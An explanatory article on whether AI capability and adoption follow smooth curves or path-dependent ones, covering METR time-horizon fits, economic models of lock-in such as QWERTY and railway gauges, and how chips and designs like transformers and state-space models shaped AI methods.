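# Path dependence and uneven trajectories in AI capability and adoption

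## What smooth, path-dependent, non-reversing and uneven trajectories are

A technology's trajectory is how its abilities, use and effects change over time. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) usually begin with a smooth trajectory. They fit one simple curve to past measurements and extend it. Such a curve has no breaks, and its next step depends only on the present level, not on how the technology reached that level.

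Real change can depart from this picture in several ways. Early accidents can determine a much later outcome, which economists call path dependence. An effect can outlast its cause, which physicists call hysteresis. AI researchers speak of jaggedness when a system does hard things well and easy things badly, and of a discontinuity when progress comes in a jump. These are separate properties, and testing for each means asking a different question, although writers often group them under the slogan "history matters".

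Most of the evidence on AI concerns language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a large language model as a model that learns from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. It contains a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights, over billions or trillions of examples, to reduce the model's mistakes. The developer can keep the finished weights private or publish them for anyone to download. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a score, which researchers use to compare models.

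### The exponential and the S-curve

The best-known smooth curve in AI is based on measurements in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research organisation that tests AI systems, mostly on software tasks. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, then finds a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, which is usually several times shorter.

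METR describes the growth of the horizon with an exponential curve:

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/T)

Here h₀ is the starting level, t is the time since the start and T is the doubling time. Equivalently, growth is proportional to the level already reached, dh/dt = r·h, with r = 0.69/T. This is a strong assumption because it requires that whatever drives the growth keep pace with the level for as long as the curve runs, and that there be no ceiling.

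Small changes in T greatly change the result. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At these doubling times, a one-hour horizon would grow in two years to 13 hours, 48 hours and nearly 300 hours respectively. A true exponential would have the same doubling time whatever the starting year, so the data already depart a little from the formula. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With an older task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates that if capability keeps doubling every seven months, AI in 2030 will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023.

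The logistic curve, or S-curve, adds a ceiling K:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Growth is now dh/dt = r·h·(1 − h/K). While h is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. As h nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does growth. The turning point t₀, called the inflection point, comes when h is half of K. The equation assumes that a fixed limit exists and that the growth rate relative to h falls in proportion to the remaining room.

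The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. In this example both start at 3 and have the same r, chosen so that the exponential doubles every period, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100:

| Periods elapsed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 |
| Logistic | 3 | 6 | 11 | 20 | 33 | 50 | 66 | 80 |

After two periods the gap is less than a tenth, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in real measurements. For example, METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

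METR chose not to fit a logistic curve because it sees no slowdown in the data and because tiny differences in the early points would produce wildly different ceilings. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to 15 leading models and put its inflection point in the past, on 6 June 2025. Their curve fits the measured horizons much more closely than METR's. But they chose it to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR worked with the horizon's logarithm, so the comparison favours them, and they acknowledge that it is not direct. They claim only that the data alone cannot rule out either exponential or logistic growth.

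Later measurements count against that S-curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, and the best models around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 probably passed that within months. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling is still possible, as is a series of S-curves. Ge and colleagues prove that several logistic curves multiplied together can look exponential for a long time, because a new technique takes off as an older one flattens. In that case, the growth lasts only as long as new techniques keep arriving.

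### Path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is path-dependent if different small accidents earlier in history would have led to a different outcome. The width of railway track, or gauge, is a familiar example. The economic historian Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence* that the British engineer George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from coal tramways near Newcastle because he had worked with it there. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although most engineers have preferred a broader gauge. If Stephenson had learned his trade at a mine with wider track, trains today might well run on wider track.

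David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines path dependence mathematically. A random process is ergodic if its long-run odds eventually stop depending on its past. Card shuffling is an example, because after enough shuffles the odds of each arrangement are the same whatever the original order. A path-dependent process is not ergodic, so its long-run odds depend on what happened along the way. For example, a marble on a ridge between two valleys can end up in either, depending on a slight push.

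Whether a process is path dependent can depend on which outcome is being considered. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) uses the example of the westward expansion of the United States. Which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, but settlers would probably have reached California even without the gold strike there. Page also requires that the order of past events matter. The total value of coins dropped into a jar depends on which coins were dropped but not on their order, so it is not path dependent.

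A common source of path dependence is increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur based a well-known model of competing technologies on this idea. Page argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. A constraint can also cause it, because an early choice that uses up a site or a budget rules out the alternatives.

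Lock-in is a state that no one in it would leave while everyone else stays put, although another state was once within reach. For example, a country stays locked in to driving on one side of the road because no driver gains by switching alone. David considers a system locked in once it has entered a region that it can leave only through an outside shock. He gives the example of the American telephone industry, where microwave transmission, new in the 1950s, undermined the regulatory regime that had grown up around the old network. Lock-in is not necessarily bad, since a society can lock in the best available option.

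In debates about the very long run, "lock-in" has a broader meaning. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society locks in when uncertainty about its eventual form falls sharply. The society may keep changing afterwards, but within a narrower range of possible outcomes.

Path dependence is a poor guide to how hard an outcome is to undo. Suppose some friends meet every Friday in the café where they once sheltered from the rain. If that day had been dry, they would have picked another café, so the habit is path-dependent, but one message to the group is enough to change it.

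### Hysteresis, lag and irreversibility

An electric current in a coil of wire creates a magnetic field that magnetises a steel needle placed inside the coil. When the current is switched off, the coil's field returns to zero, but the needle still picks up pins. This is hysteresis, in which a temporary cause has a lasting effect and restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state. Hysteresis does not require chance, since the needle ends up magnetised every time it goes through the same process.

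A cooling cup of tea shows lag rather than hysteresis, because it stays warm for a while after heating stops but eventually returns to room temperature. If the tea starts at 80 °C in a 20 °C room and its excess heat halves every 15 minutes, it will be at 50 °C after 15 minutes and about 24 °C after an hour. We can tell lag from hysteresis by restoring the old conditions and waiting. How long to wait depends on the normal speed of recovery, so touching the cup after ten minutes tells us almost nothing about whether it will cool completely.

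Irreversibility is a stricter condition, met only when no feasible effort could restore the old state. The needle's magnetisation is reversible, because heat or an opposing field can remove it. The field strength at which the magnetisation flips is an example of a tipping point, where one stable state disappears. Scrambling an egg is irreversible, and so is releasing a model's weights, which, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer cannot recall after publication. What counts as "feasible" is debatable, since a government may be able to afford to undo a step that a firm cannot.

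A change can be irreversible even if every path leads to it. People who live long enough grow old whatever they did at twenty, and no known treatment makes them young again. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, but if a rival would have published a similar model a few months later, such a model would soon have been in circulation anyway.

### Jaggedness and discontinuity

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as jagged if its profile of strengths and weaknesses across tasks differs markedly from the human one. A pocket calculator is jagged because it multiplies faster than any human but cannot read a street sign. Humans are uneven too, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the human population counts as smooth. A model that is better or worse than people at everything by the same margin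 is also smooth. The Google DeepMind researchers propose an index that condenses the spread of these differences from human performance into one number.

"Smooth" in this sense describes a system's profile of abilities at one moment, not their growth over time. A system can be jagged at every point in time while each of its abilities grows along a regular curve. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields of work, but at very different levels.

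A discontinuity is a jump far larger than the earlier trend predicted for that date. Fast growth alone is not enough, since a steep exponential trend already predicts large gains. Whether a jump counts therefore depends on which trend is used as the baseline. For example, suppose a new model arrives 196 days after the previous best with eight times its time horizon. If time horizons had been doubling every 196 days, the expected gain was twofold and the model is more than a year early. If they had been doubling every 89 days, the expected gain was about 4.6-fold and the model is only ten weeks early.

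### Capability, use and harm

AI capability, adoption and harm are different quantities, and each may follow its own curve. The possible shapes of these curves depend partly on whether the measure has an upper limit. A time horizon has none, but a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so it must flatten even if the underlying ability keeps growing. The share of a population that uses AI is also limited to 100%. If that share started at 10% and doubled every seven months, it would reach the limit in under two years.

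Use is also far more uneven across the world than the technology itself, and the gaps can persist even when people everywhere read about the same models. In February 2026, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reported 700 million weekly users of leading systems, with use above half the population in some countries and below 10% in large parts of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Harm depends on ability and use, but also on safeguards and on what people choose to do. Fraud can rise even if no better model appears, because more criminals learn to use an old one. Harm is the hardest of the three to chart. Bengio and colleagues find that the criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity are scarce. Harm may also persist after use stops. The increased loneliness that Bengio and colleagues report among a small share of AI companion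 users may take months to lift after a person deletes the app, or may not lift at all.

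## How early chance can decide which technology wins

An early accident can decide which technology wins only if it changes the odds of what comes next. Otherwise its effect usually fades, as an early streak of heads does in a long series of coin tosses. Economists have two simple models of how an early accident could decide the winner, and they have argued for forty years about how often this happens.

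### Pólya's urn

The mathematician George Pólya devised the first model, partly to describe the spread of infectious disease. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back with one more ball of the same colour, and repeat.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn now holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. If red comes up again, the chance rises to 3/4. After two draws, the urn holds three red balls and one black with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. It holds one red and three black with the same probability, and two of each with the remaining 1/3. Likewise, after 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

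Within any single run, however, the share of red settles down, for two reasons. First, each new ball matters less than the last. The first draw moves the share by 17 percentage points, but a draw from an urn of 1,000 balls moves it by less than a tenth of a point. Second, a draw leaves the share unchanged on average. If 70 of 100 balls are red, the share has a 70% chance of rising to 71/101 and a 30% chance of falling to 70/101, which averages to exactly 70%. From there, the share will typically drift by another four or five points. If the urn held 10,000 balls with the same share of red, it would typically drift by less than half a point.

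*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the general result that each colour's share always converges to a random limit. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every limit between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so one run might settle at 23% red and another at 81%. The urn does not quite pass Page's stricter test for path dependence, because the odds of the next draw depend only on how many balls of each colour have been drawn, not on their order.

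Slightly different rules give very different results. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the share always converges to one half, but so slowly that no real market would last long enough to show it. Feedback can also be stronger than in Pólya's version. If each colour's chance of being drawn is proportional to the square of its share, a colour with 60% of the balls has a 69% chance of being drawn next, and one colour's share eventually approaches 100%. Pemantle describes how W. Brian Arthur applied both proportional and stronger feedback to markets. Proportional feedback produces a stable split, such as the 10–15% that Apple held against IBM, while stronger feedback produces a monopoly, with early fluctuations deciding who gets it.

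### Arthur's model of two technologies

Unlike balls, buyers have preferences, and Arthur included these in a model that he circulated in 1983 as *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* and published in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters choose between them when their old machine wears out, and they keep what they choose. Half of the adopters, called R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, called S, prefer B. Each picks the technology that has the higher payoff at that moment, and a technology's payoff rises with its number of earlier users, because use brings experience and better designs. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers. Only the order in which R and S adopters arrive is random. The same model could describe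 computer chips, which become more useful as programmers write software for them, or competing designs for AI models.

Suppose that R adopters value A at 10 and B at 8, that S adopters do the reverse, and that each earlier user adds 0.1. With n_A earlier users of A and n_B of B, the payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | 10 + 0.1·n_A | 8 + 0.1·n_B |
| S adopter | 8 + 0.1·n_A | 10 + 0.1·n_B |

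An S adopter chooses A over B when 8 + 0.1·n_A exceeds 10 + 0.1·n_B, that is, when A leads by more than 20 users. (At a lead of exactly 20 the payoffs are equal, and we assume the adopter chooses B, their favourite.) Once A leads by 21, both kinds of adopter choose it. Its lead can then only grow, so B never wins another user. In the same way, a lead of 21 for B locks the market into B.

Until then, each R adopter adds one to A's lead and each S adopter subtracts one. If a fair coin toss decides each adopter's type, the contest ends when one side is 21 ahead, which takes 21² = 441 adopters on average. This is because the square of the lead grows by an average of one per adopter. If the lead is d, the next adopter changes the square to (d + 1)² or (d − 1)², which average d² + 1, and the square is 441 when the contest ends. Half of all contests end within about 335 adopters, and roughly one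 in ten takes more than 880.

The order of adoption matters here. With 21 R adopters and 21 S adopters, all 42 people choose A if the R adopters come first, because A leads by 21 when the first S adopter arrives. If the S adopters come first, all 42 choose B. If the two kinds alternate, each technology gets 21 users and either could still win.

Preferences still affect the odds. If R adopters valued B at 9 instead of 8, they would choose B once it led by 11. A would still need a lead of 21 to win, so B would win about two times in three. Weaker feedback keeps the contest open longer. With B's value to R adopters back at 8, if each earlier user added only 0.01, either technology would need a lead of 201, which takes more than 40,000 adopters on average.

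After lock-in, reversing the result becomes steadily more expensive. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 per adopter would bring S adopters back to B. When A leads by 121, the subsidy would have to exceed 10. Arthur warns that when governments try to keep both technologies alive, a small subsidy does nothing and a large one may drive out the former leader.

With constant returns, where earlier users add nothing, the effect disappears. Every R adopter chooses A and every S adopter chooses B, however far ahead either technology is. Lucky streaks still occur, but nothing magnifies them. The lead after n adopters is typically about √n, so after 10,000 adopters it is about 100, and A's share is within about half a percentage point of 50%. After a million adopters, it is within about a twentieth of a point. With diminishing returns, where each earlier user subtracts 0.1, even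 R adopters choose B when A gets too far ahead, so the lead never exceeds 21. Arthur's example of diminishing returns is hydroelectric power, because good dam sites run out.

Increasing returns do not guarantee a monopoly, because two technologies can share the market if the benefits of further use level off. In the worked example, lock-in does no harm because half the adopters get their favourite and the total payoff is the same whichever technology wins. Lock-in causes a loss only if the losing technology would have served its users better in the long run.

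### The dispute over the keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that early chance decided which typewriter keyboard won, the one whose top row of letters begins with QWERTY. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession, and the damage was out of sight because the printing point was underneath the paper carriage. Sholes spent six years improving the machine, and rearranged the keys to reduce the clashes. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

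QWERTY's early lead was tiny. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam, and several of these used the "Ideal" keyboard, which had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was rapidly moving to QWERTY.

David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. A keyboard and a typist's memory of it are useful only together, so each additional QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and each additional machine made QWERTY a better layout to learn. Manufacturers adapted to typists because they could change a layout cheaply, while typists could not easily unlearn one. Expectations may have strengthened a small lead, because people who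 expected QWERTY to win had a reason to choose it.

Besides explaining why QWERTY won, David concluded that it was the wrong system. He relied on a rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, and on US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which found that faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak himself apparently helped oversee the Navy study, and a later test for the General Services Administration, a US government agency, found QWERTY at least as efficient as Dvorak's layout.

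Some evidence does favour Dvorak's keyboard layout, so "virtually no evidence" goes a little too far. Kay (2011) defends David and Arthur in *Separating Myth from Probability* and points out that the ergonomic studies cited by their critics found Dvorak's layout 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster, though this is far less than the 20–40% that Apple advertised in the 1980s. At a gain of 5%, each day lost to retraining takes 20 days of full-time typing to recover, so an office whose typists often leave might reasonably decide not to retrain them. A child learning to type has nothing to unlearn and could type slightly faster for life, provided that the keyboards at school and work also offered Dvorak.

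Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, also found that QWERTY and foreign variants such as the French AZERTY were efficient solutions to the problems of their own settings. This makes the original layout look less like an accident, but it does not explain why people kept the layout after typebars disappeared. David's account of typists and machines remains a convincing explanation for that.

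### Three degrees of path dependence

In 1995 the critics turned from the keyboard to the theory. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence and illustrate them with imaginary versions of the contest between two video formats, VHS and Betamax:

| Degree | What the early choice led to | Video example |
|---|---|---|
| First | A lasting result that is as good as any other | The formats are equally good, and VHS wins by chance |
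| Second | A result that people later regret but could not have foreseen | Betamax turns out to be better after VHS has won |
| Third | A result worse than one that people knew about and could have reached | Most buyers prefer Betamax from the start, but each is unaware that the others agree |

Only third-degree path dependence implies an avoidable loss. David's claim about the Navy would put QWERTY in this class, because it implies that offices could have recovered the cost of retraining typists in ten days and were passing up an obvious profit.

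Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that such cases are common. They examine an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and is the better choice for a large market. In Arthur's account, everyone chooses A. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the outcome depends on who knows the payoffs. If adopters know them and benefit when others join later, they can expect a large market and choose B from the start. If nobody knows, the mistake was unavoidable. If one person knows, that person can buy the rights to B and pay early adopters to choose it. In a similar example, where landowners in two cities compete for 100 firms, the owner in the better city could afford to spend up to 2,090 on inducements, and the rival up to 1,450.

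The history of video recorders also supports them. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977. Despite this head start, Betamax was being outsold within months by VHS, which had a larger cassette and could record for longer. Accounts such as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* list VHS among the inferior technologies that won, but the two formats were otherwise closely matched and buyers wanted the longer tape.

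David replied in 2000 that path dependence describes how a process unfolds and does not by itself imply that the result is inefficient. We can explain why keyboards have the QWERTY layout without showing that anyone lost money by it. This defends the concept well, but it is weaker than his 1985 claim that QWERTY was the "wrong system".

Another possible answer is that the critics' test is too strict. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the expense of coordinating millions of users as a cost like any other. If coordination would cost more than it would gain, they conclude that nothing has gone wrong. This makes avoidable losses rare almost by definition. Whether a loss counts as avoidable then depends largely on whether a standards body or a government could have coordinated users more cheaply than the market did.

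### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water, or "light" water, to cool the reactor and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combine gas cooling with graphite. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) presents light water as dominating the market despite its reputation as an inferior technology. Cowan traces its success to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and invested heavily in its development. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched. In the worked example, this would be like the Navy placing 21 orders for A before the first electricity company arrived.

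In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make the gas-graphite design the basis of the world's nuclear programmes. But France sold the last such plant, to Spain, in 1967, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. By the end of 1975, light-water reactors dominated the world market, and only Canada's heavy-water design, CANDU, survived as potential competition.

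The case supports part of Arthur's theory. The Navy paid for experience that gave one design an advantage in a market the Navy was not trying to serve. But a military development programme is neither small nor random, so chance played a smaller part than it does in his model.

It is also unclear whether the result left anyone worse off. The designs that engineers thought were better were never developed as much, so nobody knows what they would have cost after hundreds of orders. Gas-graphite reactors did get a long, government-backed trial, and they lost. To call this third-degree path dependence, we would need to show that buyers in the 1960s knew of a better reactor and could have had it.

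Lock-in occurred among reactor designs but not across electricity generation as a whole. Arthur expected different power sources to share the market because most eventually become more expensive as their use grows.

### Railway gauges

Railway gauges provide a better test, because many regions chose separately and some later changed gauge. A railway benefits from having the same gauge as its neighbours, since trains can then run through, but gains nothing from matching a distant line if no traffic passes between them. Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, simulated such local choices on a computer and used the model to interpret the history of railway gauges in Britain, Continental Europe, North America and Australia. He found that chance events, reinforced by positive feedback, determined both which gauge became standard and how far each standard spread. Unlike Arthur's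 model, which ends with one winner, a spatial network can end with several standards, each secure in its own region.

North America had six widely used track gauges during the 19th century, and in the 1860s nine regions had their own local standards. The differences became more expensive as traffic between regions grew, especially grain shipments from the Midwest to the East. According to the magazine Trains, the Lincoln administration first planned the transcontinental railway at 5 feet, then chose 4 feet 8½ inches to match the most important eastern lines. Canadian railways converted in 1872–1873. The railways of the American South finished converting together over a single weekend in 1886.

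A southern railway that converted alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours, so this was lock-in in the strict sense. The companies escaped it by converting together. Most of the major ones belonged to a cartel, which let them agree on the change and recover the cost by keeping freight prices up. Freight then shifted from steamships to the railways, although total trade did not grow.

In Britain the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built his railway lines to a gauge of just over 7 feet. Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn’t standardise Britain’s railway* (2021) describes how workers converted the last 213 track miles over one weekend in May 1892.

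Australia took much longer. Its colonies began building to different gauges in the 1850s, and the breaks between them lasted long after the colonies became one country in 1901. *‘Breaks of gauge’ in Australian railway history* attributes this mainly to the separate territories' economic interests and to the way the federation divided power. Puffert writes in *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* that breaks of gauge within Australia and India still burden commerce. If conversion would pay for itself and only disagreement between governments prevents it, the loss is avoidable by Liebowitz and Margolis's own definition.

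Conversion was therefore possible where the gain was large and someone could organise it. But the Canadian, southern and British conversions were all to the gauge that already had the most connections, even though most engineers preferred the broader one. These conversions ended the lock-in of local gauges and made the dominant gauge even harder to replace.

### What would count against lock-in

If separate markets started with different chance events and all ended up with the same technology, the technology's merits would explain the outcome better than chance. Railway gauges fit the chance explanation because they still differ between regions. Nuclear reactors fit it less well, because light-water reactors took over the world market even though Britain and France began with another design. But this is only weak evidence against lock-in, because manufacturers sold reactors across borders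 and the national markets were never really separate.

A late entrant's victory over a rival with many more users, like that of VHS, also counts against lock-in. So does evidence that a technology becomes neither cheaper nor more useful as more people adopt it, because without that feedback a small early lead cannot decide which technology wins. Long survival alone is weak evidence of lock-in, since a city can outlive the harbour that made it rich simply because its houses are still standing.

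Another test of lock-in is to make switching easier and see who switches. David mentions that the Apple IIc computer of the 1980s had a built-in switch that changed the keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak. Users no longer had to buy a new machine, but they still had to retrain, so the fact that few switched does not show whether QWERTY was locked in. If people fluent in both layouts still chose QWERTY when both were always available, that would be strong evidence against lock-in.

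Experiments can remove more of these complications. Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets in 2009 to see how often participants would stay with an inferior product, and found no cases. They concluded that the danger was mainly theoretical. Their result seriously weakens the view that increasing returns alone readily trap people in bad choices. It applies less to keyboards or railways, because a laboratory session can't reproduce decades of trained typists or thousands of miles of track.

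## Path dependence in AI methods, chips and suppliers

If small accidents in the history of AI had gone differently, researchers might now favour other methods, run them on other chips and buy from other companies. Some of these choices are much harder to undo than others. A method that needs its own chips may take a decade to establish, while a company can sometimes change its supplier of AI models almost at once.

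### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that ideas in AI often win because they suit the available chips and software, not because they are better. In her account, researchers can judge a method only by running it, so one that runs slowly on existing chips looks like a failure. Chip makers then design for methods that already have paying users. When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and made commercial sense only if its use lasted more than three years. The new chips speed up the winning methods and do little for others, so unusual ideas become relatively more expensive to try and fewer people try them. Chips thus extend an early lead, as users' experience does in Arthur's model.

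Hooker's main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. Researchers had most of the ingredients by 1989, including backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight should change during training. But most of the field did not accept deep networks, which have many layers, until the 2010s.

Ordinary processors (CPUs) were slow at running neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers called matrices. A CPU works through instructions in sequence and fetches its data through a single channel, which limits its speed. Engineers built special AI computers in the 1980s, but mostly for LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited the rival approach of writing out knowledge as logical rules. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games and animation, suited neural networks better because they do many simple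 calculations at once. Researchers began training networks on GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

This is good evidence that chips determined when neural networks succeeded, but weaker evidence that chips determine which method succeeds in the long run. Until the mid-1980s, most researchers took the logical approach, which also had programming languages and machines suited to it. Neural networks eventually overtook it, although unsuitable chips had delayed them.

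The effect would be lasting only if a good idea were still held back by the lack of a suitable chip. Hooker's candidate is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips (TPUs). Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have outperformed other designs on hardware that suited them, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to model.

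### The transformer and Nvidia

Almost every leading language model is a transformer or a close relative of one. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Its central operation, attention, compares each token (a word or part of a word) with earlier tokens to find which are relevant. Earlier language models processed text one token at a time, which left much of a GPU idle. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens at once through large matrix multiplications, so it suited the chips researchers already had.

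Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the GPUs used for AI, benefits from a similar feedback loop. Its CUDA software, released in 2007, lets programmers use Nvidia's GPUs for general calculations. Programs written for CUDA make Nvidia's chips more useful, which helps sell more chips and gives more programmers a reason to learn CUDA, much as typists and QWERTY typewriters once reinforced each other.

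AI developers that use other makers' chips instead of Nvidia's may still be subject to the hardware lottery. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, so a leading developer can manage without Nvidia. But Google designed TPUs for matrix multiplication, which Nvidia's GPUs also do well, and capsule networks ran badly on both. If Nvidia had stuck to video games, a different company might have profited from AI chips, and AI might have developed in much the same way.

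### Whether the alternatives are catching up

Full attention requires about a hundred times as many comparisons when a text is ten times longer. State-space models, such as the Mamba family, instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so their computation grows only tenfold. Linear attention works in much the same way. In both, the fixed-size summary can lose details needed later.

These designs already compete with transformers at small scale. In *Mamba-3* (2026), a state-space model with 1.5 billion weights scored 2.2 percentage points higher than transformers on language tasks. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) tested a larger model, with 7 billion weights, that mixes the two kinds of layer. It was comparable to an existing transformer, except that three in every four layers used a fixed-size summary. It matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after training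 on 49% fewer tokens. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two companies' products, which usually differ in data and training as well as design.

Developers have also adopted hybrids at the largest scales. According to *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026), recent Chinese models such as Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 replace most of their attention layers with linear attention. Developers do not always have to train a hybrid from scratch. In *Distill-then-Replace* (2026), researchers converted trained transformers into hybrids for particular tasks, and the best hybrid performed about as well as the original or better in 132 of 162 combinations of model, method and task.

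*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the designs of eleven leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as of 22 September 2026. All of them use attention in some form, but no single version has taken over. Some use full attention, some compare only selected tokens and some are hybrids. Whether the field has narrowed therefore depends on whether we count these versions as different methods. Researchers may also be studying a wider range of designs than these released models include.

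Diffusion language models are a larger departure. An ordinary, or autoregressive, model writes one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion model starts with blanks and fills in several at once, which makes it faster to run. The objection has been the cost of training, because a widely cited estimate put the computation needed at 16 times that of an autoregressive model of equal quality. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check this figure:

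| Diffusion model | Training computation relative to an autoregressive model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, older scoring method | 17.8 times |
| Same models, scored in the order they actually fill the blanks | 12.8 times |
| Newer design, blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 times |
| Newer design, blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Newer design, blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

Measurement error therefore accounted for more than a quarter of the original gap. The last rows make diffusion look slightly better than it is, because a model that fills in four tokens at a time is already close to one that writes them one by one. But even at blocks of 32 tokens, the gap is less than half the old estimate, and it shrank because of researchers' work on the design rather than new chips.

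Chips tuned to transformers help text diffusion in one respect, though *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warned that they might hold it back. An Nvidia H100 can do about 300 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so when it generates one token at a time for each of a few users, most of its calculating units wait for data. With a diffusion model that generates blocks of 32 tokens, it can work on 256 tokens at once for 8 users. Wang and colleagues chose their main block sizes with the chip's ratio of calculations to bytes read in mind. Existing chips can evidently run diffusion models well, but they also influence which diffusion models people build, as Hooker would expect.

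### The case for convergence

The opposing view is that the path matters little. Different designs are trained on much the same text and the same kind of task, so with enough computation they may all reach similar abilities. Results like those above fit this view well.

A simple formula makes the claim precise. A model's loss L measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls with the computation C used in training roughly as

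L = a · C^(−b)

where a and b depend on the design. If two designs have the same b, their curves keep the same relative distance at every scale. Wang and colleagues found b = 0.0618 for autoregressive models. With that value, a rival whose loss is 7% higher at the same budget needs 1.07^(1/0.0618), or about three times, the computation to catch up, whether the budget is small or enormous. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) derives the same constant multiple for a formula that also includes a minimum possible loss, although it takes the shared exponent as a hypothesis.

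If a design always needs a constant multiple of its rival's training budget to reach the same loss, the handicap amounts to a delay. When developers double their training budgets every six months, a design that needs three times the budget reaches any given loss about nine and a half months after its rival, and one that needs sixteen times the budget reaches it two years after. On this view, similar AI would have appeared slightly earlier or later if developers had adopted a different design. The argument is serious, and it explains why researchers can change designs without a visible break in the trend.

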